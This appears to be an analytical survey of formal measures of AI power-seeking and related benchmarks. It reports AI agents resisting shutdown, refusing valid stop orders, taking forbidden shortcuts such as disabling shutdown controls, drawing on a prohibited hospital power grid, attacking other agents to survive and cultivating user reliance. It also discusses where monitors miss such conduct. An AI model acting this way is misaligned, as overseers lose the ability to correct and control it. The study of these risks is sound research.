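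In the comments on *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Daniel Kokotajlo found it odd that total power increases as everyone plays worse. Turner replied that this reflects something real, because bad players are easier to exploit. Kokotajlo has a point, though, because crediting a beginner with the power to win when she can't find the winning moves repeats the lottery problem that led Turner and colleagues to define a version of POWER for bounded agents.

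Stavrianos takes the theorem to suggest a general principle of *power-scarcity*, that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. But the theorem covers only players whose interests are exactly opposed. Two agents whose goals vary independently can't be playing a constant-sum game, because changing one agent's goal would change their total payoff. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an AI that wants paperclips and has no preferences about people.

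In games at the other extreme, all players receive the same reward. Stavrianos suspected that everyone could then have as much POWER as in their own best case, and a follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats the two extremes as limits of a general relationship between alignment and scarcity. Shared goals don't guarantee this outcome, however. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 1 if they meet at the cinema, 0.5 if they meet at the pool, and nothing if they miss each other. If both are in the habit of going to the pool, each has a POWER of only 0.5, because neither gains by going to the cinema alone. A reader of the original post raised a different doubt about scarcity, suggesting that new ideas can open up options for everyone, as the invention of futures contracts did.

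### A person and an AI in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) reports experiments on the case between these extremes, in which two agents have unrelated goals. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human first learns the best policy for each of many random goals while the AI moves at random. The experimenters then freeze the human's policies, and the AI learns the best response to them for each of its own goals. Each agent's POWER is the normalised average value it gets when both follow their learned policies.

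The order reflects an assumption that advanced AI will learn so much faster than people that human behavior will seem fixed by comparison. It also avoids choosing between several equilibria. But because the human never adapts to the AI, the human's score measures how well habits formed without the AI work once it is present, rather than the best a person could do. The score will be too low for anyone who can adjust.

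The main environment is a maze with 31 cells. Each agent has a random reward between 0 and 1 for every pair of positions the two agents can occupy, and their rewards are independent. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWERs across all pairs of positions. A negative correlation means that when one agent has more POWER, the other tends to have less.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
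|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Harris and simonsdsuo call this pattern *instrumental misalignment by default*, because the agents' goals have a correlation of zero. The effect on the human can be small. In one example with short-sighted agents that can share a cell, moving the AI from a corridor to a junction lowers the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.653.

Part of the pattern comes from how the experiment defines goals. Rewards depend on both agents' positions, so the human faces a new set of rewards whenever the AI moves, even if the agents can pass through each other. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own position and neither could block the other, each agent's POWER would also depend only on its own position, and the correlation across all pairs of positions would be zero.

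When the agents are forbidden to share a cell, they can physically block each other. Short-sighted agents both lose POWER when they stand next to each other, so their interests conflict slightly less than when they could share a cell. The interests of far-sighted agents conflict more. The AI's POWER is highest, and the human's is low, in positions where the AI can trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9. The AI probably benefits because trapping the human lets it keep both agents in the pair of positions it likes best. An AI that cared only about its own position would have little reason to trap the human, except to keep the human out of its way.

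On a smaller grid of nine cells, where the agents could share a cell, the correlation between POWERs was about −0.5 for independent goals and 1 for identical goals. For cases in between, the experimenters gave the agents identical goals some of the time and independent goals otherwise. The correlation between POWERs reached zero when the correlation between goals was about 0.2, though that figure depends on this way of mixing goals. With identical goals, the human scored slightly higher when the AI was in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were swapped (0.914). The AI's freedom of movement matters more to both agents because the AI is the one that adapts.

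These are a few examples chosen from hundreds of runs, and the experimenters describe their conclusions as anecdotal. In early tests, they found that the AI's behaviour during the human's training affected the results fairly strongly. The maze results are good evidence that unrelated goals can produce conflict over positions, but weak evidence of how often this would happen.

### Measuring people's power directly

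Another approach leaves the AI's power aside and measures people's. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham propose giving an AI the objective of increasing human power, without having it guess what anyone actually wants. A person $h$ in state $s$ has power

$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(s,g)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta=2$$

where $g$ runs over the person's possible goals and $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that they would reach $g$ if they had that goal. Someone who can choose among $k$ goals and be sure of success has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so a choice between two is worth 1 bit. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability, as it did for the voucher and the raffle ticket. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, is worth 0 bits, because the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1.

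Heitzig and Potham calculate the probabilities by assuming that people make mistakes and follow habits, so extra options can reduce a person's power. Suppose someone facing a menu is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option. With 6 options, they get what they want 60% of the time and have 1.09 bits of power. With 20 options, they get it 28% of the time and have 0.65 bits. An AI with this objective would therefore offer a short menu, whereas one that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham also assume that people plan for the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out, which they don't consider realistic, but this assumption gives the AI a reason to make binding promises.

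To combine people's power into one number, the AI adds up $2^{-W_h}$ over everyone, which gives the most weight to those with the least power. It tries to keep this total low. Suppose it can divide resources worth 4 bits between two people, and each person's power in bits is proportional to their resources. An equal split gives a total of 0.5, a split of 3 and 1 gives 0.625, and giving everything to one person gives about 1.06. Total resource holdings are the same in all three cases, but the AI prefers the equal split. If power rose steeply enough with resources, the AI would prefer to concentrate them.

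The AI counts both present and future power, with a mild penalty for uneven power over time. It maximises only *softly*, choosing better actions more often instead of always taking the best one, in case the formula misses something important. In a small grid test, a human stood behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This is encouraging, but the test included only one person, so it could not show how the robot handles conflicts of interest between people.

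*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. Changing the objective to the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user also received less reward. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to the weaker person than a plain sum does, which might help in some of the remaining layouts.

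### A fairer objective and its side effects

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham put the proposal on firmer foundations in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They had picked many of the earlier formulas for convenience, and they now derive most of them from explicit conditions. For instance, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must count as an improvement, and discounting everyone's abilities equally must not change which situation ranks higher. With a few more conditions, these force the combined power of a population to take the form

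$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where $I_h$ is individual power in bits and $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest.

The paper proves that if everyone has 1 bit, no gains to $k$ other people can make up for taking away one person's last choice, as long as $k\le 2^{\xi}-1$. The 2025 paper set $\xi=1$, which protects a person against gains to only one other. With that value, an AI could take away one person's last choice between two options if it gave two others five options each. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require a $\xi$ of about 20.

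Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI with this objective might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can understand. They say it might also give people false beliefs about one another if true ones would make them worse at reaching their goals. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, since people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, unless it expected people to press it too often or thought that they relied on it too much.

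Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it, so it is unclear whether the effects are undesirable. This is not very reassuring, because the measurement comes from the AI's model of the world, and the paper warns that such a model could become biased toward outcomes the AI favors. The formula also has no term for the AI's power, so it doesn't reflect a widening power gap between people and the AI as long as people's own scores rise. Heitzig and Potham did not study how one person's power affects another's.

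These scores also measure what people can achieve given how the AI actually behaves, so someone whose robot carries out every request has a high score even if they would be helpless without it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if it might some day start acting at random, or even acting to reduce people's power. This would give it a reason to limit how much people depend on it.

### An adviser that only talks

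Oberman builds the measure of human power itself around the possibility that the AI's help stops or turns hostile. His AI can't act. It sends messages, and a person either follows them or does what they would have done anyway. The fraction of behaviour that follows the advice is $\varepsilon_t$, which changes with use:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

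The term $\eta(m_t)$ is how much the current message builds reliance, and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later can't find the route alone.

The person's power is what they can still guarantee, whatever the adviser sends. For a goal $u$,

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

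where $\pi$ is the person's own plan and $\sigma$ is the adviser's way of choosing messages. The worst-case idea that Turner set aside for games returns here, for one side only. The adviser's power is how far it could move events from the course they would take without it, measured by the discounted time spent in each situation and the actions taken there. Oberman uses different measures for the two sides because he wants to know what the person can secure and what threat the adviser poses, and an ability to wreck things is part of a threat.

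He proves that as reliance rises, the adviser's power can't fall and the person's guarantee can't rise for any goal, so the person's position gets weakly worse in the dominance order. The proof requires that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. Without that condition, more reliance could hurt the adviser. For example, an adviser that could only recommend B but wanted the person to do A would be better off with someone who ignored it.

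In his smallest example, the person chooses between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they always choose the hard one. The adviser's working messages both push towards the easy task, so the person can guarantee only $1-\varepsilon$ per round. The adviser wants approval. A message that cultivates reliance lowers its approval by 0.1 in that round and closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. Approval in each later round is higher by the amount of reliance gained, because people who rely on an adviser rate the same answer more highly. The discount factor is 0.95, and reliance doesn't fade within a session.

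If a session starts with no reliance and lasts fifteen rounds, cultivating in the first round raises approval by 0.01 in each of the other fourteen. After discounting, this gain is worth about 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost by cultivating, so the optimal adviser never cultivates. In a sixteen-round session the gain is about 0.102, so the adviser cultivates once. It doesn't do so again because a second message would have only fourteen rounds left in which to raise approval. Reliance therefore reaches just 1%, and the harm at this threshold is slight. If the relationship had no end, the same adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds, after which the person would follow it about 47% of the time.

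The adviser's goal is the same in these cases. Oberman concludes that a check at launch can't bound the eventual loss unless it accounts for how long the relationship will last. Resetting reliance to zero every fifteen rounds removes the incentive to cultivate it in this example. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose. Neither measure restores what someone has already lost, such as a career given up on bad advice.

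Even a kind adviser lowers the guarantee. If it always recommends the hard task, the person gets 1 in every round, but could secure only $1-\varepsilon$ if the adviser changed course. That counts as a loss if one cares about being at someone's mercy even when they are behaving well. Oberman does, and cites the republican tradition in political philosophy, which treats exposure to arbitrary power as a lack of freedom.

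The model leaves out the common practice of learning from advice. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can respond like this has a guarantee at least as high as someone who cannot, but whether it still falls steadily as reliance grows is an open question. He also leaves out the loss of skill through disuse, which would make the person worse off even if the adviser had no incentive to cultivate reliance.

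The adviser's holdings of money, energy and computing time stay the same over the 64 rounds. Oberman calls its growing influence the "analogue of resource acquisition", because influence gained now helps it gain more later. But reliance belongs to a particular relationship and, like the library card, can't be sold.

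## Which dangerous behaviours each measure detects

An audit of an AI adviser's accounts would not reveal its influence. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue that "power" has three meanings in arguments about AI risk, and that the kind we can expect an AI to seek differs from the kind that threatens people.

*Resource control power* is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity. Directing other people's decisions would count, as would controlling all the iron on Earth, but controlling a moon of Jupiter would not, because people don't need it. *Goal robust power* means being well placed to achieve your own goal whatever happens. If two travellers are taking a bus to the airport, the one who can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down has more of this power. *Goal agnostic power* means being well placed to achieve a wide variety of goals,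 as judged by an observer who doesn't know which one you have.

These notions fit the three formal measures only loosely. Resource holdings are the closest to resource control, but a president commands an army without owning it or being able to sell the command. An agent can also hold resources that give it no control over anything people need, such as fuel on a probe near another star.

Goal robust power resembles attainable utility for the agent's own goal. If the bus breaks down one time in ten, the attainable utility of catching the flight is 1 for the traveller with taxi money and 0.9 for the traveller without it. But this difference disappears if the modeller leaves out breakdowns, and robustness is largely meant to cope with events that nobody listed. Attainable utility can also be higher for a fragile plan than for a safe one, since a one-in-ten chance of something worth 20 has a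 higher expected value than a certain 1. Levinstein and Rushing mention such gambles as exceptions to their rule that it is rational to seek robustness.

Goal-agnostic power is close to average optimal value, with the observer's beliefs as the distribution of goals. It also depends on what the agent can do, so the version of POWER for bounded agents matches it better than the ordinary version.

### From robustness to control

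Goal-robust power is predictable because almost any agent with a distant goal does better if it can cope with surprises. How an agent will become robust is much harder to predict, because that depends on its goal and abilities. Money is little use to someone who wants to become a monk, and a car is little use to someone who can't drive. The threat to people comes from resource control, because an AI with enough of it could decide whether humanity survives. Anyone predicting catastrophe therefore has to show that becoming robust would involve taking control of what people need.

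Levinstein and Rushing use the presidency of the United States to show how this step can fail. They say nobody controls more resources than the president, but the job would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or stay out of the news. They think most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi would not need to seize chip factories. It might do better by making sure that a resilient economy keeps producing chips, or by seeding the galaxy with hardy microbes engineered to do the calculation. They conclude that, without knowing an AI's goal, we should be agnostic about whether it would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, and they put the probability that it would at 25%.

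The presidency example shows that controlling resources can be a poor way to get what you want, but much of what makes the office unattractive is particular to people, who have one body and a limited working day. A system that can run many copies of itself could hold an office with one copy and pursue its goal with the rest. The pi machine example isn't very reassuring either, because an economy can keep producing chips without feeding people. The argument still has a gap, though, and so do the formal measures, because an agent can score high on average optimal value without controlling anything that people need.

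### Six behaviours

In the town example, an agent with two coins can choose among home, the cinema, the pool and the theatre, so its average optimal value is 4/5.

Suppose the agent's operators try to switch it off, and it permanently disables the switch. Its average optimal value is then 4/5. Complying would have left it one permanent state and an average of 1/2, so resisting is worth 0.3 more, which fits the theorems on shutdown. Attainable utility for the theatre goal is 1 instead of 0. The agent's account contains two coins either way, so resource holdings don't detect the behaviour. The other two measures detect it only by comparison with compliance. A monitor that tracked average optimal value over time would show no change, because the value was already 4/5 before the agent resisted.

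Resource holdings are the best of the three measures for detecting an agent that amasses money, because they keep rising after the other two have levelled off. Hoarding beyond that point may still harm others who needed the money, but none of the three measures captures that harm.

Acquiring knowledge can raise one measure while lowering others. If the agent knows only the way home and pays one of its two coins for a map, its holdings fall from 2 to 1. Ordinary average optimal value falls from 4/5 to 3/4, because it is calculated as if the agent had always known the way to the theatre, and the agent can no longer afford to go there. The version for bounded agents rises from 1/2 to 3/4, because the agent can now find the cinema and the pool. Only the bounded-agent version would detect an AI system that had taught itself to break into computers.

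Reliance needs a slightly different example. An assistant recommends one of four shops to a customer, who follows the advice with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise goes to the usual shop. If the assistant's goals concern where the customer shops, with independent uniform rewards, its average optimal value per visit is

$$\varepsilon\cdot\tfrac45+(1-\varepsilon)\cdot\tfrac12$$

As $\varepsilon$ grows from 0.1 to 0.9, average optimal value rises from 0.53 to 0.77. Attainable utility for the goal of sending the customer to a particular new shop rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The assistant's resource holdings don't change. The other two measures wouldn't change either in a model that covered only the assistant's own servers, because its states wouldn't include the customer's choices.

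An agent may also pay to destroy someone else's options. Suppose Ana has two coins and Ben has one, and she spends a coin to block the only road from his house. Ben's average optimal value falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Ana's falls from 4/5 to 3/4, and her holdings fall from two coins to one, so she has lost power on both measures. Her attainable utility for the theatre falls from 1 to 0. The penalty on side effects would include that loss, but it would be no larger than if she had simply lost the coin, unless one of the auxiliary goals concerned Ben.

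The last case is an agent that spends everything on one irreversible project, such as paying both coins for a theatre seat it can never leave. Its holdings fall to 0 and its average optimal value to 1/2. Its attainable utility stays at 1 for the theatre goal and falls to 0 for each of the others. A dangerous version would be a machine that covers all the farmland with solar panels to power a single calculation. It would seem to be giving up power while doing the damage, because it would be turning resources with many possible uses into one fixed result.

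A continuous record of holdings might show the agent accumulating resources before such a project, but not if it spends them as fast as it takes them. The agent in the Bit Universe can burn one bit and use the energy before burning the next, so it could strip the inhabited region without ever holding more than one unit.

| Behaviour | Average optimal value | Attainable utility | Resource holdings |
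|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | higher than after complying | higher for nearly every goal | no change |
| Amassing money | rises until nothing is left to buy | rises for goals that need more money | rise |
| Acquiring skills or knowledge | rises only on the version for bounded agents | rises only if measured by what the agent knows how to do | no change, or fall by the cost |
| Gaining users' reliance | rises if the model includes users' choices | rises for goals that depend on users | no change |
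| Destroying others' options at a cost to itself | falls | falls for most goals, may rise for goals about the victim | fall |
| Spending everything on one irreversible project | falls | holds steady for the project, falls for other goals | fall |

The measures also flag harmless behaviour. An assistant that saves a copy of a document before editing it keeps more options open, which is usually what its user wants. A payment system may hold a large balance that belongs to its customers. Thorstad's Dreamland is an extreme example, since its many options are all ways of counting sheep. Distinguishing these cases from dangerous ones requires knowing what the options are for and who else needs the resources.

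### Tests that count resources

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of 134 text-based games. It measures an agent's power by adding up four quantities over a playthrough: physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being, and social influence. This measure is mostly a count of resources, although social influence can't be traded the way money can.

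Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran ten of the games with an agent trained only to score points. On a scale where a random agent gets 100, the trained agent got 164 for power, 177 for reducing other characters' well-being and 162 for ethical violations such as stealing and killing. Power and harm rose together partly because of how they are measured. Influence on well-being counts towards the power score, and all three scores are totals, so a longer playthrough can raise them all.

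Mujtaba and colleagues then steered the agent towards or away from particular behaviours. Power rose with killing, physical harm and stealing, but fell as deception and spying increased. They suggest this is because the games often offer deception as a milder alternative to violence. An agent with a lower power score may therefore use more deception.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) recorded harm separately from resources. In their simulation, four copies of a language model try to survive for 13 turns, and each uses one unit of energy per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a power grid. The prompt forbids using the grid because it supplies hospitals and homes. Some of the 11 models tested, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never used the grid. The four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B used it about 31 times per run when energy was scarce,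 and about 20 times even when they all started with enough to survive.

Mohammadi and Yavari's *greed index* divides the energy the group acquires by the minimum that everyone needs to survive. Their comparison of safeguards on two models gives 18 pairs of averages, each pairing the index with the number of times the agents used the grid. In 17 pairs, the index equals one fifth of grid use plus a constant that depends only on how scarce energy was. The index tracks harm this closely because the grid is the only large source of energy. If there were a large legitimate source, agents could get the same score without hurting anyone.

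Counting only what an agent takes beyond its needs also misses attacks made to survive. *Human Values Matter* (2026), on communities of language-model agents, classifies an attack as self-preservation if the attacker needs the resources to survive, and as power-seeking if it is already secure. The victim may lose just as much either way. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent in 83.3% of trials when energy was running out, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. These percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials of each kind. The 2026 paper's classification would not count attacks by an agent about to run out of energy as power-seeking.

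Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, applied the idea of need to computer access. Seven language models attempted 2,800 system administration tasks in an isolated Linux environment. An action was counted if it gained the model resources or control beyond what the task required, such as adding its own key to the administrator's account while setting up remote login. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks, but human reviewers considered 11 of these benign. The corrected rates ranged from 0% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. It would finish a task and then, without being instructed to, start the next one in a list it could see. Azarm and colleagues attribute this to hallucination rather than strategy.

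The power-seeking score excludes the study's most striking result, which is that the models often refused to stop when ordered. Partway through the task, a security alert with the correct code told the model to abandon it. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, reasoning that an attacker could have stolen the code, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The researchers recorded these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification, so Opus had a power-seeking rate of only 1.0%. Suspecting a forged order is a more innocent reason to carry on than self-preservation, but the model is still disobeying a valid order to stop.

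### Tests of useful shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether agents behave dangerously because it is useful. Each of its seven tasks has an official route and a shortcut, such as moving another team's credits without approval or disabling the controls that would shut down a training run. The shortcut usually makes the task easier to complete, so the test comes closest to measuring attainable utility for one assigned goal. It doesn't show whether the same shortcut would help with many goals.

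Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The researchers also varied the conditions:

| Change in conditions | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Task described as critical | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut permitted | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | 8.1% | 0.5% |

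The last row is the best evidence that usefulness matters, because the rules were the same in both conditions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users. In most of the cases they could confirm from the transcripts, the model had tried the official route first.

The total of 86 overstates the misconduct, because the rates imply that about 18 of the cases came from conditions in which the rules permitted the shortcut. The tasks were also short and had no real victims, so the test measured agents' willingness to take certain steps, not the harm that would follow.

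### Estimating empowerment

Calculating empowerment by counting outcomes doesn't work for an agent that reads web pages, because the same situation can appear in countless different wordings. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, trained a neural network to estimate a related quantity from records of what agents did:

$$\mathcal E=\mathbb E_s\big[I(a;s_*\mid s)\big]$$

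Here $I(a;s_*\mid s)$ is the information that the agent's action $a$ in state $s$ carries about a randomly chosen later state $s_*$. The original version of empowerment uses the policy that maximises this information, while this one uses the agent's actual behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors that lead to permanently separate places. Its choice carries at most 1 bit if it picks each door half the time, at most 0.47 bits if it picks the same door nine times in ten, and 0 bits if it always picks the same door. A system that pursued a single harmful goal in a completely predictable way would therefore score zero.

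The researchers compared this score with task performance for four models on copies of real websites. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 for three of the four types of site. There was no clear relationship for the fourth, an online shop, and the correlation across all the sites together was 0.39. This comparison is evidence that the score can track capability, and it comes closer than the other results to testing average optimal value. It doesn't show that the score tracks harm, because the researchers compared the score with success at assigned tasks.

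Another experiment tested whether the empowerment score would pick out moments when an agent gains access. GPT-4o had to find a password before it could manage an online shop, and it logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (The estimate can be negative even though true empowerment can't.) The method picked out an important step without anyone labelling it in advance. But the agent needed to log in to do its job, so a monitor based on this score would have raised an alarm about permitted behaviour.

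Other high scores came from errors. On a customer-service test, some small models invented invalid commands, and the variety of error messages they got back raised their scores even though they had no useful control. On a copy of Reddit, a Qwen model left the test site for the real internet in about 40% of runs. Its score therefore overstated its capability, but I think it could still serve as an alarm, since operators would want to know that the agent had got out, even by mistake. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so it could miss growing reliance.

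### What an auditor can measure

Resource holdings have a large practical advantage because existing systems often track them already. Banks keep ledgers, cloud providers record computing time, and an operating system can list an agent's permissions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could detect most shortcuts by checking the final state of the system, without interpreting the model's reasoning.

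A ledger doesn't show how an agent earned its money. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes experiments in which language-model agents with competing profit goals divided markets between them and colluded without an explicit agreement. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), optimising two pricing agents' prompts for profit did not significantly change their total profit, but it moved each agent's profit closer to the monopoly level. An auditor who looked only at total profit would miss, for example, a change from profits of 60 and 40 to 50 each, even though the more balanced arrangement would probably be more stable.

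Average optimal value covers more kinds of power, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a realistic environment. A computer system with 30 on/off settings has about a billion states. The calculation needs an optimal value for each state under each goal, so even a sample of 1,000 goals would require about a trillion values, without including any people in the model.

The version for bounded agents is easier to estimate when the agent follows instructions, because an evaluator can assign it many goals and see how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 200 varied tasks without an administrator's password and 150 with it, so the password raises its average success rate from 0.45 to 0.75. Two hundred tasks are enough to distinguish a gain this large from chance, but not a gain of one percentage point. The result also depends on the choice of tasks, and an agent that refuses some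 of them or deliberately underperforms will appear less powerful than it is.

An evaluator worried about a specific danger can instead estimate attainable utility for a few chosen goals, such as copying files out of a secure system or continuing to run after a stop order. This takes far fewer trials than averaging over many goals, but it misses any danger that nobody thought to include. The estimate also measures what the agent can do when asked, so a separate test is needed for what it does unprompted. Azarm and colleagues tested this for stop orders with a single alert message.
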